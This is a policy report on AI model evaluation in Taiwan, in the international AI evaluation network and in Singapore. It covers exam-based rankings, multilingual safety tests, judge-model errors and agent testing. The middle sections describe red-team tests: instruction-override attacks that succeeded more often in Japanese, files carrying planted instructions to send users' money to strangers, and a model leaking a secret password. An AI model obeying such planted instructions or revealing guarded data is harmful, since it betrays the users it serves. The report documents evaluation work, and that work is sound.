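The centre is now better known for ranking language models by how well they fit Taiwan. Digital minister Lin Yi-jing said on 29 July 2026 that the centre had assessed 163 models on their traditional Chinese, their understanding of Taiwanese society and their alignment with Taiwan's values, according to Taiwan News. By 2 September it had assessed 188, including models from the United States, Europe and China. The centre added 25 models in five weeks, which suggests that software does most of the scoring.

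The centre takes language questions from the Chinese papers of Taiwan's university entrance exam and social questions from the social studies papers, using the past five years of exams. The values questions draw on matters where Taiwanese society broadly agrees, according to the ministry's announcement, which 邱 (2026) reproduces in *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果，攜手產官打造可信任AI生態系*.

Exam questions cost little, and experts have already checked the answers. But the questions are public, so a model may have been trained on them. The centre could check for this by comparing each model's results on the newest paper with those on older ones. Another weakness is that much of the Chinese exam has little to do with Taiwan. *115 學年度學科能力測驗 國綜 試題分析報告*, an analysis by the Taipei teachers 李 and 張, shows that the 2026 paper had questions about the Taiwania, a native tree, but also about the ancient philosopher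 Han Fei and mistakes in a Sherlock Holmes story. A mainland Chinese model that has learned the classics could do very well on Han Fei and still get Taiwanese vocabulary wrong, for example by confusing the words for potato and peanut.

*數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4* (吳, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol came first in September, followed by Anthropic's Claude-Fable-5, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and a model from the Taiwanese company Yating. Yating's model has 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while the minister put each of the top three at more than a trillion. Its fourth place may be the most useful result in the ranking for a hospital or court that wants to run a model on its own computers, because a small model that performs nearly as well costs far less to run and keeps working if a foreign supplier withdraws.

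The ranks should be read with caution because the ministry's announcement does not explain how the three parts combine. With equal weights, a model that scores 95 on language, 95 on society and 70 on values would lose to one that scores 85, 85 and 95, by 86.7 to 88.3. If language counted double, the first model would win by 88.8 to 87.5. Chance could also produce gaps this small. Companies still advertise their ranks. In May the Taiwanese firm APMIC announced that its model ACE-1 had made the top five and come first on values, according to Wang in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5*.

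The minister gave one example of a values question, about the relationship between the media and the government. In Taiwan the accepted answer is that the media keep watch on the government, while in China it is that they speak for it. A model that gives the Chinese answer as the right one for Taiwan has failed. But the wording of the question matters, because asking what role the media play in Taiwan tests knowledge, while asking what role they ought to play tests something closer to opinion. The ministry calls the criterion "understanding" of Taiwan's values, while Taiwan News calls it "alignment" with them, and a model could easily have one without the other.

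Most Americans and Finns would also choose the Taiwanese answer. If many of the questions resemble this one, the score mainly distinguishes the views of liberal democracies from China's, which would help explain why three American models lead a ranking meant to promote "sovereign AI". The minister argues that a model usually carries the outlook of the country that trained it, but on questions like this one, an American outlook apparently leads to the same answer as a Taiwanese one.

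### The case for local tests, and what they leave out

The best argument for testing in Taiwan is the failure of a Taiwanese model. In October 2023 Academia Sinica, the national academy, released a model adapted for traditional Chinese and withdrew it within days because it had given Beijing's answers to users' simple questions. For example, it gave the country's national day as 1 October, when China celebrates the founding of the People's Republic. A tester in London or Washington would probably not have thought to ask that question. Tang has described similar work, in which people tried to get models to give mainland answers in a Taiwanese setting, and said that OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 often failed.

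The Control Yuan (監察院), which supervises the rest of Taiwan's government, investigated the shortage of Taiwanese text behind such mistakes. Its report, *調查報告*, criticises the digital ministry for doing too little about the shortage. The team that built TAIDE had to gather data largely by itself. It had only 58 public-sector data sets, and just two of them were complete on the government's open-data site.

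The ministry has since assembled a training collection that grew from 600 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to 6.5 billion in its first year, with material from more than 200 agencies, according to 報新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026). More than half comes from the environment ministry, which supplied research on subjects such as water quality and climate. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on over 15 trillion tokens, more than two thousand times as many. The collection is too small to train a large model from scratch, but it can help adapt an existing one. The ministry now supplies training data and tests models, while also promoting the local companies whose models it tests.

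None of these tests measures whether a model could help someone attack a power station or make a biological weapon. The security test in the 2024 guidelines covers safeguards, not capability. A model could rank first on Taiwan's values and still be very useful for hacking Taiwan. This is a large gap for a country that faces so many cyberattacks, but filling it would require deeper access to American models than the public products provide.

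Taiwan has less excuse for leaving deepfakes out of the ranking. Parliament passed a basic law on AI in late 2025 and asked for studies of how AI affects children, human rights and gender. Experts placed deepfakes among the top three risks in all three studies, according to the Central News Agency's *AI應用兒少、人權與性別影響評估 專家示警深偽風險高* (2026). An exam cannot show whether a product will make a fake video of a candidate on request. The centre could find out by sending a few hundred requests to the public product, and the answer would be useful in any country that holds elections.

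A values score also lets a government decide which answers are right, much as China does by requiring public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Taiwan's test is voluntary, however, and a low rank does not keep a model off the market. The minister also says the test uses only questions on which the government and the opposition agree. This rule is sensible because it keeps the ruling party's positions on domestic disputes out of the answer key, but someone still has to declare that the two sides agree, and a later government could be less scrupulous. Publishing the questions, or letting opposition parties veto them, would make the test easier to trust.

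Competition may also make it harder for a ministry to distort its results, since anyone can compare them with a rival's. *TMMLU+* (2024), an independent set of traditional Chinese questions in 66 subjects, made its data and code public so that anyone can check the answers. The company behind it, iKala, updated it in September 2026. iKala also sponsored an article in 數位時代, *AI 夠不夠「台」，誰說了算？* (2026), whose title raises the question of who gets to decide whether an AI is Taiwanese enough. The question is fair, though iKala has a commercial interest in the answer.

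### Substitutes for membership

Private organisations can invite Taiwan without a vote that China could block. In 2025 the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, an American non-profit that has worked in more than 145 countries, set up an advisory group on AI and elections, covering issues including biometric identification, data governance and the authenticity of content. Taiwan's Central Election Commission became a founding member, alongside election officials and technologists from countries including Ukraine, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, and Tang joined as a technology expert. Membership is a seat, the lowest of the five steps of influence, but a well-chosen one, because election officials in Kenya or Brazil can use advice on pre-bunking without their foreign ministries having to address Taiwan's status. The group cannot give Taiwan access to unreleased models, and it has no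 authority over the companies that make them.

Some groups of governments also include Taiwan in their work. Since 2023 it has been an observer in the Freedom Online Coalition, whose member governments work together on human rights online. In 2025 it co-signed three of the coalition's statements, on AI and human rights, internet shutdowns in armed conflict, and digital public services, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *International AI Initiatives*, though co-signing does not show that Taiwan helped write them. The statement on shutdowns calls for the protection of communications infrastructure in wartime, which seems especially relevant to Taiwan's Matsu islands.

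Bilateral work depends mostly on the United States. Since 2015 the two governments have run the Global Cooperation and Training Framework, which brings officials from other countries to workshops on subjects such as disinformation and cyber security. Japan, Australia and Canada later joined as partners. In September 2026 the digital minister went to Washington to discuss cooperation on AI and cyber security with officials, think tanks and technology companies (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan digital minister discusses AI, cybersecurity during U.S. visit*, 2026). In Long's terms this is derivative power, which Washington can withdraw whenever it wants better relations with Beijing.

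Tang has tried to reach the developers directly. In cyber security, emergency response teams report weaknesses so that companies can fix them before more attackers find out. Tang wants frontier developers and outside testers to share threat intelligence and the results of attempts to break models in the same way, and has reported "quite positive responses" from the companies. For example, if testers in Taipei found a phrasing that made a model produce fake ballot-stuffing videos, they would tell its developer, which could warn others whose models might have the same fault. Taiwan can take part in this kind of sharing without diplomatic recognition, but it depends on companies acting on what they receive, and a positive response in conversation does not commit them to do so.

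The centre also offered developers regular reports on whether each update had made a model better or worse, in exchange for letting it test the model before release. The reports would be based on Taiwanese questions that developers might not find elsewhere. Tang pointed out that the centre could test open-weight models without permission. It has less leverage with developers of closed models, because early access to a frontier model is valuable and risky to grant, and a company may not think a report on the model's traditional Chinese is enough in return.

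The minister's newest idea is to sell evaluation, computing infrastructure and cyber security to countries that want an alternative to relying on the United States or China. Other countries could easily adopt the evaluation method. Estonia, for instance, could take questions from its own school-leaving exams, add some on which its parties agree, and have a first ranking within months. But countries could also copy such a simple method without paying Taiwan, so the sales may come mainly from software and advice. The method would work just as well for a government that has jailed its opposition, because that government could declare a consensus on anything.

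Taiwan would gain more influence from other governments copying its tests than from sales, because a test that other governments adopt counts as the fourth step. To allow this, the centre would have to publish enough of its questions and scoring for foreign testers to reuse them. Developers could then train their models on the published questions, so the centre would need to withhold some and write new ones every year, as Taiwan's exam setters already do.

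## The international evaluation network: what smaller members contribute to joint tests

Singapore has about a quarter of Taiwan's population but, unlike Taiwan, is a member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has led part of each of the network's three published joint tests. The tests mostly used open-weight models, so members could contribute without help from AI companies.

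### Ten members and no powers

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced AI or develop ways to test it. The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco that November. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

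Singapore is the only member of the network with fewer than ten million people. Kenya has more than fifty million but is by far the poorest member. The American and British institutes have the most influence, partly because they have the closest ties to the companies that build frontier models, and all the other members are smaller by comparison.

The network's members compare methods, run tests together and write guidance. The network sets no rules and cannot make a company hand over a model, fix a fault or postpone a launch. Member governments do not have to act on its findings.

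In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and dropped the old name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United Kingdom became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. Two members had removed "safety" from their own names earlier that year, when Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network's new name is accurate, since most of its published work concerns how to measure models, and little of it concerns what governments should do with the results.

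### From a pilot to ten languages

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three joint tests. The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the first, a pilot in November 2024, and tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks, or standard sets of questions. The Americans ran a test in 14 languages, and the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The pilot's report mentions "input" from other members without naming them, so it is unclear whether Kenya, where Swahili is a national language, contributed.

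A much larger exercise followed in February 2025. The United Kingdom led a cyber security part, for which France supplied its own benchmark. Singapore led a multilingual part, with Japan as co-leader. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the multilingual part worked. The testers chose 699 English prompts on five subjects: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and attempts to talk a model out of its rules. Members translated them, in full or in part, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, which produced over 6,000 new prompts.

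Singapore then ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, using its own open-source testing software. Another language model marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and noted whether the tested model had refused the request. Reviewers in the members' institutes marked the same answers by hand, following a guide Singapore had written. Where a reviewer and the judging model disagreed, the reviewer's verdict counted.

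On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Vij and colleagues do not reveal which was which. Results in other languages were mostly within 10 to 15 points of those in English. The safeguards were weakest against attempts to override the model's instructions. Japan's testers found that such attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, though, English did about 8 points worse than the best other language with one model and about 14 points worse with the other.

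Differences of a few points between languages mean little here, because the scores come from a single run and some languages had only one reviewer. In some cases the test barely measured the language. Canada's reviewer found that one model answered the Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin another 42% of the time.

### One set of answers, two scores

The judge model made a large difference to the results. For 400 answers to Japanese prompts, Vij and colleagues give both the judge's verdicts and the human ones:

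| 400 answers to Japanese prompts | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, marked by the judge | 41 | 89.8% | 67 |
| First model, marked by people | 81 | 79.8% | 152 |
| Second model, marked by the judge | 11 | 97.3% | 150 |
| Second model, marked by people | 30 | 92.5% | 224 |

The judge missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and nearly two-thirds of the second's. If a government set a pass mark of 85%, the first model would pass on the judge's marks but fail on the human reviewers'. The second model scores higher either way, but its lead is 7.5 points on the judge's marks and nearly 13 on the reviewers'.

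Across all the languages, the judge and the human reviewers disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model's answer covered what condition the hair had to be in and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought the details encouraged the user to go ahead.

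The judge also made cruder mistakes. In a French test, the model was supposed to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It refused to reveal the password but added that the password was not "Delta012", and the judge passed the response. The judge also gave different verdicts on the same story about a gunslinger with illegal ammunition, depending on whether the story was in English and he had a Western name or in Farsi and he had an Afghan one.

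The human scores are better, but they can also be wrong. Japan's reviewers could see the judge's verdicts and which model had written each answer. This may be one reason they never accepted an answer the judge had rejected. Korea's four reviewers sometimes disagreed sharply, and some changed their minds when they marked an answer again.

Translating test prompts can change a model's score. One English prompt asked the model to forge handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds much more innocent. If the model helps, a reviewer who knows the English prompt will probably fail it, while one who reads only the Malay may see nothing wrong. In a category of 100 prompts, ten such errors could move the score by up to ten points, about the size of the gap between English and many of the other languages. Singapore's testers proposed agreeing on a list of important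 verbs and nouns before anyone translates.

Differences in national law can also change what a prompt tests. Canada's reviewer pointed out that copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada in 2016, so a request that would infringe copyright elsewhere was harmless there.

A model's poor command of a language can also be mistaken for safety. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of a small Llama model with 100 harmful requests in English and five other languages. The model would reproduce English song lyrics, but it appeared to comply with copyright in Yoruba because it could not write the language fluently. The testers therefore left the copyright requests out of their results. The test took about two hours on a consumer computer, so even a very small institute could afford one like it.

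### Agents with access to money and passwords

In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents, models that use tools such as email or a bank account to carry out a task in several steps. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led those on hacking.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fraud and leakage tests had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents used only simulated tools. In some tasks the user asked for something criminal, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored or refused the instruction. A third group of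 tasks left out a detail that a careful assistant would ask about, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a document.

The larger model, whose weights are closed, passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller, open-weight model averaged 23%. Both rates are much lower than in the chat tests. An agent failed if it did harm, but also if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, could not get the tools to work, so the smaller model's score does not mean that it did harm 77% of the time. In English, agents failed to carry out roughly 30% of the harmless tasks. Because a single pass rate combines danger with incompetence, France proposed extra measures to separate them, such as how often an agent completes a criminal task from start to finish.

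In Canada's analysis of the Farsi results, both models did worse overall in Farsi than in English, but the smaller one did 8 points better in Farsi on leaks of information. The Canadians think this was because it was less able to follow the planted instructions in Farsi, and they expect models to become less safe in that language as they get better at it. If they are right, a good score in a less common language may not hold for the next model, so testers would have to repeat the test with each release.

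Two judge models did even worse at marking agents than the single judge did at marking chat answers. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In one case the judges classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans, so testers cannot correct for the error by subtracting the same amount from every score.

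For the hacking tests, the United Kingdom, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two other open-weight models 119 practice puzzles, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time to see what affected the score. Rewording the instructions, taking away a tool, or raising the amount of text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made no significant difference. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Raising the temperature hurt one of the two models, but Seah and colleagues' detailed results indicate that it was Model E, while their summary lists Model F.

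Some of the failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one puzzle told the agents to open encrypt.txt when the file was actually called encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Chance also affected the results. On the easier benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts but not on others. The finding about token limits may not hold for today's models, since Seah and colleagues warn that a more capable model could make better use of a higher limit.

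### Who designed the tests and who ran them

The smaller members' contributions to the 2025 exercises were very unequal, as the records of Adan and colleagues and the two test reports show:

| Member | What it designed or wrote | Models it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Marking guides, scoring tools and overall analysis for the multilingual and the fraud and leakage tests | All the main tests in both |
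| Japan | Translations of a Japanese safety dataset; Japanese analysis | Its own Japanese tests |
| Australia | Extra measures for agents; Mandarin analysis | Mandarin chat tests and hacking tests |
| France | A cyber benchmark, new agent tasks and an alternative prompt for the judge; French analysis | Its own version of the agent test |
| South Korea | Experiments with temperature and model size; Korean analysis | Those experiments |
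| EU | Analysis of the hacking tests | Hacking tests |
| Canada | Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu analyses | None recorded |
| Kenya | Ten fraud tasks with their tools; Kiswahili analysis | None recorded |

Only people who know the language could have done some of this work. For example, a Canadian reviewer noticed that a Farsi answer had recommended sending defence secrets through a messaging app popular with Farsi speakers. Australia, France, Korea and the EU also ran models on their own initiative or in parallel with the leaders, so they learned how to repeat the tests.

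Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control over a test. Some members decide what counts as harm and how to score it, while others supply tasks, data or languages within those rules. Singapore has helped set the rules since the beginning. Kenya has only contributed within them, although its role has grown. In the multilingual test it marked and analysed Kiswahili answers. For the agent test it also wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which added risks from its own region. Singapore's team ran those tasks and scored them by its own rules. Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automated judges were least reliable.

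Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing resources reserved for testing, so it may be unable to run its own ten fraud tasks on a new model. Kenya has no recorded model runs, and the records do not show whether it wanted to run models and could not, or agreed to leave that work to others. Canada has no recorded model runs either, although it is a rich country.

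Official budgets suggest that money only partly explains members' roles in the joint tests, though the budgets cover different periods and tasks. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI safety institute in 2023. The US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. In 2022, Singapore set aside S$50 million for a research centre that later became its institute. The Canadian and Singaporean sums are worth roughly the same, yet Singapore led part of every exercise.

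Staff numbers are no easier to compare, but the agent report's author list gives a rough idea of who did the work. Adan and colleagues count 12 authors from Singapore, 11 from Britain, 14 from Australia, 9 from Canada and 4 from Kenya. A dozen people were apparently enough for Singapore to lead one of the two parts of the network's largest test. This is encouraging for a country like Estonia or Costa Rica, although Singapore's team also had mature testing software.

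In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) expected Japan, and perhaps Canada and the EU, to rely mainly on evaluations by others, given their resources, talent and access to companies. Canada has largely done so in the joint tests, but Japan co-led one within months, and the EU was running hacking tests by the summer of 2025.

### From joint tests to written guidance

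In February 2026 the network published eight points on which its members agree, in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They should choose whether to measure a model at its best or in ordinary use. They should check their results for faults, for instance by reading transcripts, and report each evaluation separately. Headline findings should make sense to non-specialists. Results should include estimates of uncertainty and hold up outside the test. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures.

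Most of this is ordinary good practice, but the network's own tests had shown that testers easily fall short of it. The multilingual scores came from a single run, and reading transcripts can catch faults like the wrongly named file.

The members left five questions open:

- whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm
- what to test first when money, people and time are short
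- how much to publish when the details could help somebody misuse a model
- how flexible a standard template for reports should be
- how to test a whole AI system, such as a bank's chatbot with its filters and databases, as opposed to the model inside it

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and finished its first best-practice document, which is for outside evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the document, which explains how to set objectives, choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's real ability, keep logs and find bugs. The next round of guidance will focus on agents.

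Smaller members took on three of the open questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Canada argued for openness by default, with exceptions for material such as biological or cyber test data and methods that have broken safeguards. France addressed the shortage of resources by advising evaluators to ask first what decision a result would inform and what result would change it, then to start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. This is probably the most useful advice for a small institute, because it gives a reason to skip most tests.

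Smaller members may have shaped some of the guidance, but this is hard to prove. The point about languages and cultures matches what the Singapore-led multilingual test found, and Canada had urged the network to consider regional and cultural context in later exercises. If their experience led to that sentence, they reached wording, the third of the five steps of influence. But NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes the consensus as reflecting many of CAISI's "ongoing efforts", including its draft guidance on benchmarks. The smaller members and CAISI could each have influenced different sentences.

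The evidence is better for the fourth step, that members have adopted each other's methods. In 2025, reviewers from six other members marked answers using Singapore's guide. The agent test reused much of the multilingual test's design and corrected some of its faults. It used two judges instead of one and kept their verdicts off the reviewers' main marking sheet. But those members were taking part in tests that Singapore was running, which is weaker evidence than if they had chosen its method for their own tests.

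Adoption outside the network would matter more. Singapore published the multilingual prompts and measures online, so any outside organization can reuse them. However, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, which also compares safeguards across languages, uses requests from a different public collection.

### Who sets the direction

The best argument that small members can gain influence through the network is that findings about testing methods stay useful longer than scores for a particular model. Google had released Gemma 3 before the network published its report on Gemma 2 in June 2025, so the scores were already becoming outdated. But the finding that an automated judge can miss half of the unacceptable answers in Japanese is still useful to anyone who tests models in that language. A small institute can make such a finding with an open-weight model and a few native speakers.

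The objection is that the large members decide what this work is for. According to NIST, CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network and participates to promote approaches that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Every government pursues its interests in such bodies, most less openly, but the United States has unusual means of doing so. The network's best-practice document builds on NIST's guidance. Even in the agent test, which the United States skipped, the testers used CAISI's version of one of the two hacking benchmarks. NIST also credits CAISI with founding the network, although the governments had agreed on the plan in Seoul.

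*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the American withdrawal from joint testing has made the network's coordination "increasingly nominal". That seems too strong, since nine members ran their largest exercise without the United States, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting five months later. But the Americans skipped the laborious testing and still shaped the guidance, which Kenya could hardly have done.

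Singapore complicates the objection, because it is one of the members that decide how the tests work. It seems to have gained that position by joining early with working software and offering to run everything. Later members probably can't do the same, since the network does not need a second set of marking guides. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant should lead at least one part of a test, receive direct access to the models, and be free to keep using the data and tools afterwards. Under this proposal, Kenya could lead the fraud tests and repeat them in Kiswahili whenever a widely used model changes.

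Even Singapore has no documented case of reaching the fifth step, which is changing a decision by a company or a great power. The published reports omit which model received which score. This probably makes companies and governments more comfortable with joint testing, but it also spares the developers any public pressure. In one test of a Mistral model and a Google model, attacks on one of them worked more than twice as often in Japanese as in English. Its developer may have read this and fixed the problem, but outsiders can't tell from the report which company that was.

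## Singapore: testing tools, research agendas and a forum for small states

Singapore could lead so many of the network's tests because it already had testing software and people who knew how to use it. Its government released its first tool for checking AI systems in 2022, two years before the network existed. Singapore has since begun hosting a meeting where American and Chinese scientists agree on priorities for safety research, and organising small states that buy most of their AI from abroad. Much of this work goes through one agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital industry. Lee Wan Sie of IMDA helped coordinate the writing of the research agenda and runs the foundation that makes the testing tools.

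### Tools for testing AI products

IMDA designed AI Verify, the 2022 tool, for systems such as a program that scores loan applicants. A company uses it to check a system against 11 principles, including fairness, safety, transparency and human oversight. Software measures some of these, for instance by comparing the program's accuracy for men and women. For others, the company documents its own procedures, such as who can overrule the program. The company gets a report that it can show to customers, but the report does not give a pass or fail. More than 50 companies, including IBM, Dell, Hitachi and UBS, took an interest in the pilot version, according to The Edge Singapore.

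Chatbots need other tests because they can produce almost any text. Project Moonshot, a free toolkit released in 2024, puts fixed sets of questions to a chatbot and scores the answers. It also does automated red teaming, in which a program keeps trying hostile prompts to make the chatbot misbehave. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot CICD*, which documents a version for software developers, the tests cover four risks from IMDA's testing guidelines, the Starter Kit: invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. In a chatbot for hospital doctors, examples might be a made-up dose, an abusive answer, the release of another patient's records, or a prompt that makes the chatbot ignore the hospital's guidelines.

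The Global AI Assurance Sandbox matches companies that use AI with firms that test it. In a pilot in early 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA paired 17 companies with 16 testing firms. By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors in 12 countries and territories, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest group had 13 members, so the total probably includes the pilot's 17. Thirty is a modest number for a year's work, but the applications are real products. One was Changi General Hospital's chatbot, which gives junior doctors guidance on diagnosis and doses. The technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank tested an internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai typed in Latin letters.

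The two companies in each pair agree on their own commercial terms and have three months to finish the tests and write a case study, which the AI Verify Foundation publishes. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS told the foundation that choosing the tests and interpreting the results was harder than running the tests and computing the numbers.

The sandbox covers applications and excludes the models they run on. A test can therefore show whether the hospital's chatbot gives the right dose, but not whether the underlying model could help someone attack the hospital's network.

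In May 2026 the AI Verify Foundation announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, and it has since approved the first group. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. Firms have to show technical competence and sound finances and commit to doing business in Singapore, so the scheme is partly a way to build a local industry. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers that accreditation does not guarantee an AI system's safety, and that a test does not cover later updates.

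The Singapore AI Safety Institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, is mainly responsible for research on testing. The government created it in May 2024 by giving the title to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre. According to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*, the centre's S$50 million grant comes from IMDA and the National Research Foundation and also pays for work on other "trust technologies", so the sum overstates what Singapore spends on AI safety through the institute. The institute's mandate is to fill gaps in the science of AI safety and give the government scientific advice. Its first four areas of work were testing, the safe design and deployment of models, checks on content, and governance. Besides its part in the network, it has tested agents with South Korea's institute and run a red-teaming contest for participants from 14 countries, according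 to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### Agents, companies and the case for binding rules

In January 2026 IMDA published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is guidance for organisations that use AI agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the digital ministry (MDDI), sets out four areas of advice. An airline whose agent handles refunds, for example, could cap the agent's payouts and limit the data it can see. It could require staff approval for anything above the cap. It could test the agent before launch and let it contact only approved services. It should also train its staff and tell customers that they are dealing with an agent. The approval points matter because, according to the framework, people cannot continuously watch every agent once there are many.

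The guidance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA updated the guidance in May with contributions from over 50 organisations, including Amazon's cloud business, Google, Salesforce and the Singaporean bank DBS.

Companies also influence the testing tools. IMDA wholly owns the AI Verify Foundation, but when it launched the foundation in 2023 it named seven "premier members" to set the strategy for AI Verify, according to Human Resources Online. They were IMDA itself, Aicadium (which belongs to the state investor Temasek), Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce and Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary. These companies know a great deal about how AI products fail, but they also have an interest in tools that help them sell products and in avoiding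 rules that would delay a launch. On the day IMDA announced the updated guidance on agents, the government signed an agreement under which OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to Singapore. These ties give the government reasons to keep the companies happy, though they don't prove that any company weakened a test.

When testing is voluntary, the worst companies can avoid it. MangaChat tested its chatbot, which offers emotional support to children, in the sandbox. A competitor with a more dangerous product could choose not to apply, and parents would have no report to read. Even a conscientious company might not submit a product that it expects to do badly.

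The government defends its approach in a press release on the Economic Development Board's website, *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026). It prefers writing guidance and building tools with industry and researchers to regulating from the top down, so that organisations can innovate within known limits. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, gave a better reason at a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, recorded in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). She compared AI with the Airbus A380, whose wake is so turbulent that other aircraft have to keep their distance. Aviation authorities could not guess the safe distance and needed extensive tests to find it.

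This is a good argument for testing before making rules, but a weaker one for keeping those rules voluntary, because aviation authorities made the distances compulsory once they had the evidence. Singapore does pass binding rules when it sees a clear enough threat. In 2024, for example, its parliament banned digitally manipulated videos of candidates during elections. Market size may partly explain its caution elsewhere. *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, links the preference for testing over hard rules to Singapore's relatively small AI market. A developer could respond to a demanding Singaporean law by not launching there, but it would hesitate to skip the EU.

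### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss what AI safety researchers should work on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) describes how they reached a common text. A committee of eight scientists prepared a draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 33 governments, and on existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Three of the eight worked in the United States, two in China, two in Canada and one in Singapore. Everyone at the conference could comment in writing and in person, and the writers revised the draft several times to keep what most participants agreed on. Two of the five writing coordinators came from IMDA.

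The text divides technical research into risk assessment, development and control. For an agent that schedules repairs to a power grid, risk assessment would cover how likely the agent is to cause a blackout and how bad the blackout would be. Risk assessment also includes making measurements repeatable and letting outsiders examine a model without giving them a chance to steal it. Development means specifying what the agent should do, building it to do that, and verifying that it does. Control means monitoring the agent in use and stepping in when it goes wrong. In 2025, control also included tracking AI across the economy and preparing society for its effects.

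The American contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, while the Chinese contributors came from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. All took part as individuals. Staff of the British, Japanese, Korean and French testing bodies and the EU's AI Office also contributed, but nobody from the American testing body did. American and Chinese researchers had therefore agreed on priorities without committing either government.

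The organisers made agreement easier by leaving out research on AI policy, and with it the questions that most divide the United States and China, such as who may buy advanced chips and whether to slow AI development. Companies and countries may still compete over some of the technical research, but Tegmark and colleagues give examples of "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing results. Boeing and Airbus, for example, share safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry.

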